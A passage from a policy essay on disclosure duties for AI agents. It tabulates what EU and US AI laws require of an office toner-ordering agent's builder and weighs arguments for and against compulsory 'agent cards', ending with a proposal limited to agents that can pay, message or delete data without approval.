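| Technical documentation of the model | Google | The EU's AI Office, on request |
| Summary of the training data, and a transparency report | Google | The public |
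| Notice that an AI agent is writing, and for which office | The builder, through the agent's design | The supplier's staff |
| Critical safety incidents involving the model | Google | State authorities |
| How often the agent orders the wrong cartridge | Nobody | |
| Its spending limits and approval steps | Nobody | |
| Changes to the tools it uses | Nobody | |
| A record of a disputed order | Nobody | |

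"Nobody" here refers only to rights under the AI-specific laws. The office can require any of these items in its contract with the builder, and data protection law may let the colleague who asked for toner see personal data about the request. The shop has the fewest ways to get an answer because it has no contract with the builder.

The office doesn't have to produce any documents under these rules. The builder is responsible for the Article 50 notice, even though the office decides which suppliers the agent can email. A sensible contract would require the office to provide its correct name and leave the notice switched on.

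### Should agent cards be compulsory?

The legislatures of California and New York both found that the major AI model developers had voluntarily published risk frameworks, but that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. Disclosure is worse for agents, since only four of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index have system cards. A legal duty to disclose would also remove the disadvantage of reporting errors honestly, because competitors would have to report theirs too.

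Mandatory disclosure would most help those with no bargaining power, such as the shops an agent visits. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes California's approach as starting with structured transparency and building the evidence for later regulation. This argument applies well to agents, since nobody yet has good figures on how often they make serious mistakes.

One argument against a mandate is that it would burden small builders. The European Parliament and Council acknowledge in the Omnibus that late standards and unfinished arrangements for assessing systems made compliance more burdensome than expected. They also weakened the Act's duty to train staff about AI, partly because of the burden on smaller companies, and promised small and medium-sized firms a simplified form for Annex IV. A law that applied the full list to every office agent would probably lead to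 copied text or push small builders to sell through large platforms.

Disclosure laws can also be too vague. When Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act, she objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A law on agent cards would be harder to write, because "AI agent" has no settled legal definition and customers can configure one product in thousands of ways. A narrow definition would leave out simple agents that can still spend money, while a broad one might cover every email filter.

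A compulsory card might also become the most that companies disclose. A legal minimum can require very little, as the half-page transparency report shows, and a company that now publishes more might decide that publishing only the minimum is safer. California tries to avoid this by encouraging developers to disclose more than the law requires, but the extra disclosure is still voluntary.

These objections are strong against a long compulsory card for every agent, but weaker against a short one for agents that can make payments, send messages or delete data without approval. Because the requirement would depend on those abilities, lawmakers wouldn't need to define "agent". The card could state who is responsible, which actions the agent can take without approval, what limits those actions, and whether anyone has tested the whole product.

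A builder could lawfully answer "none" to the last question, so a small builder wouldn't have to pay for tests it can't afford, but it would have to say it had run none. The law could also forbid false entries, as the state laws already do for catastrophic risk. If the builder of the toner agent wrote on its card that the agent asks before paying an unfamiliar shop, knowing that it doesn't, the office could report the builder to a regulator instead of only changing suppliers.
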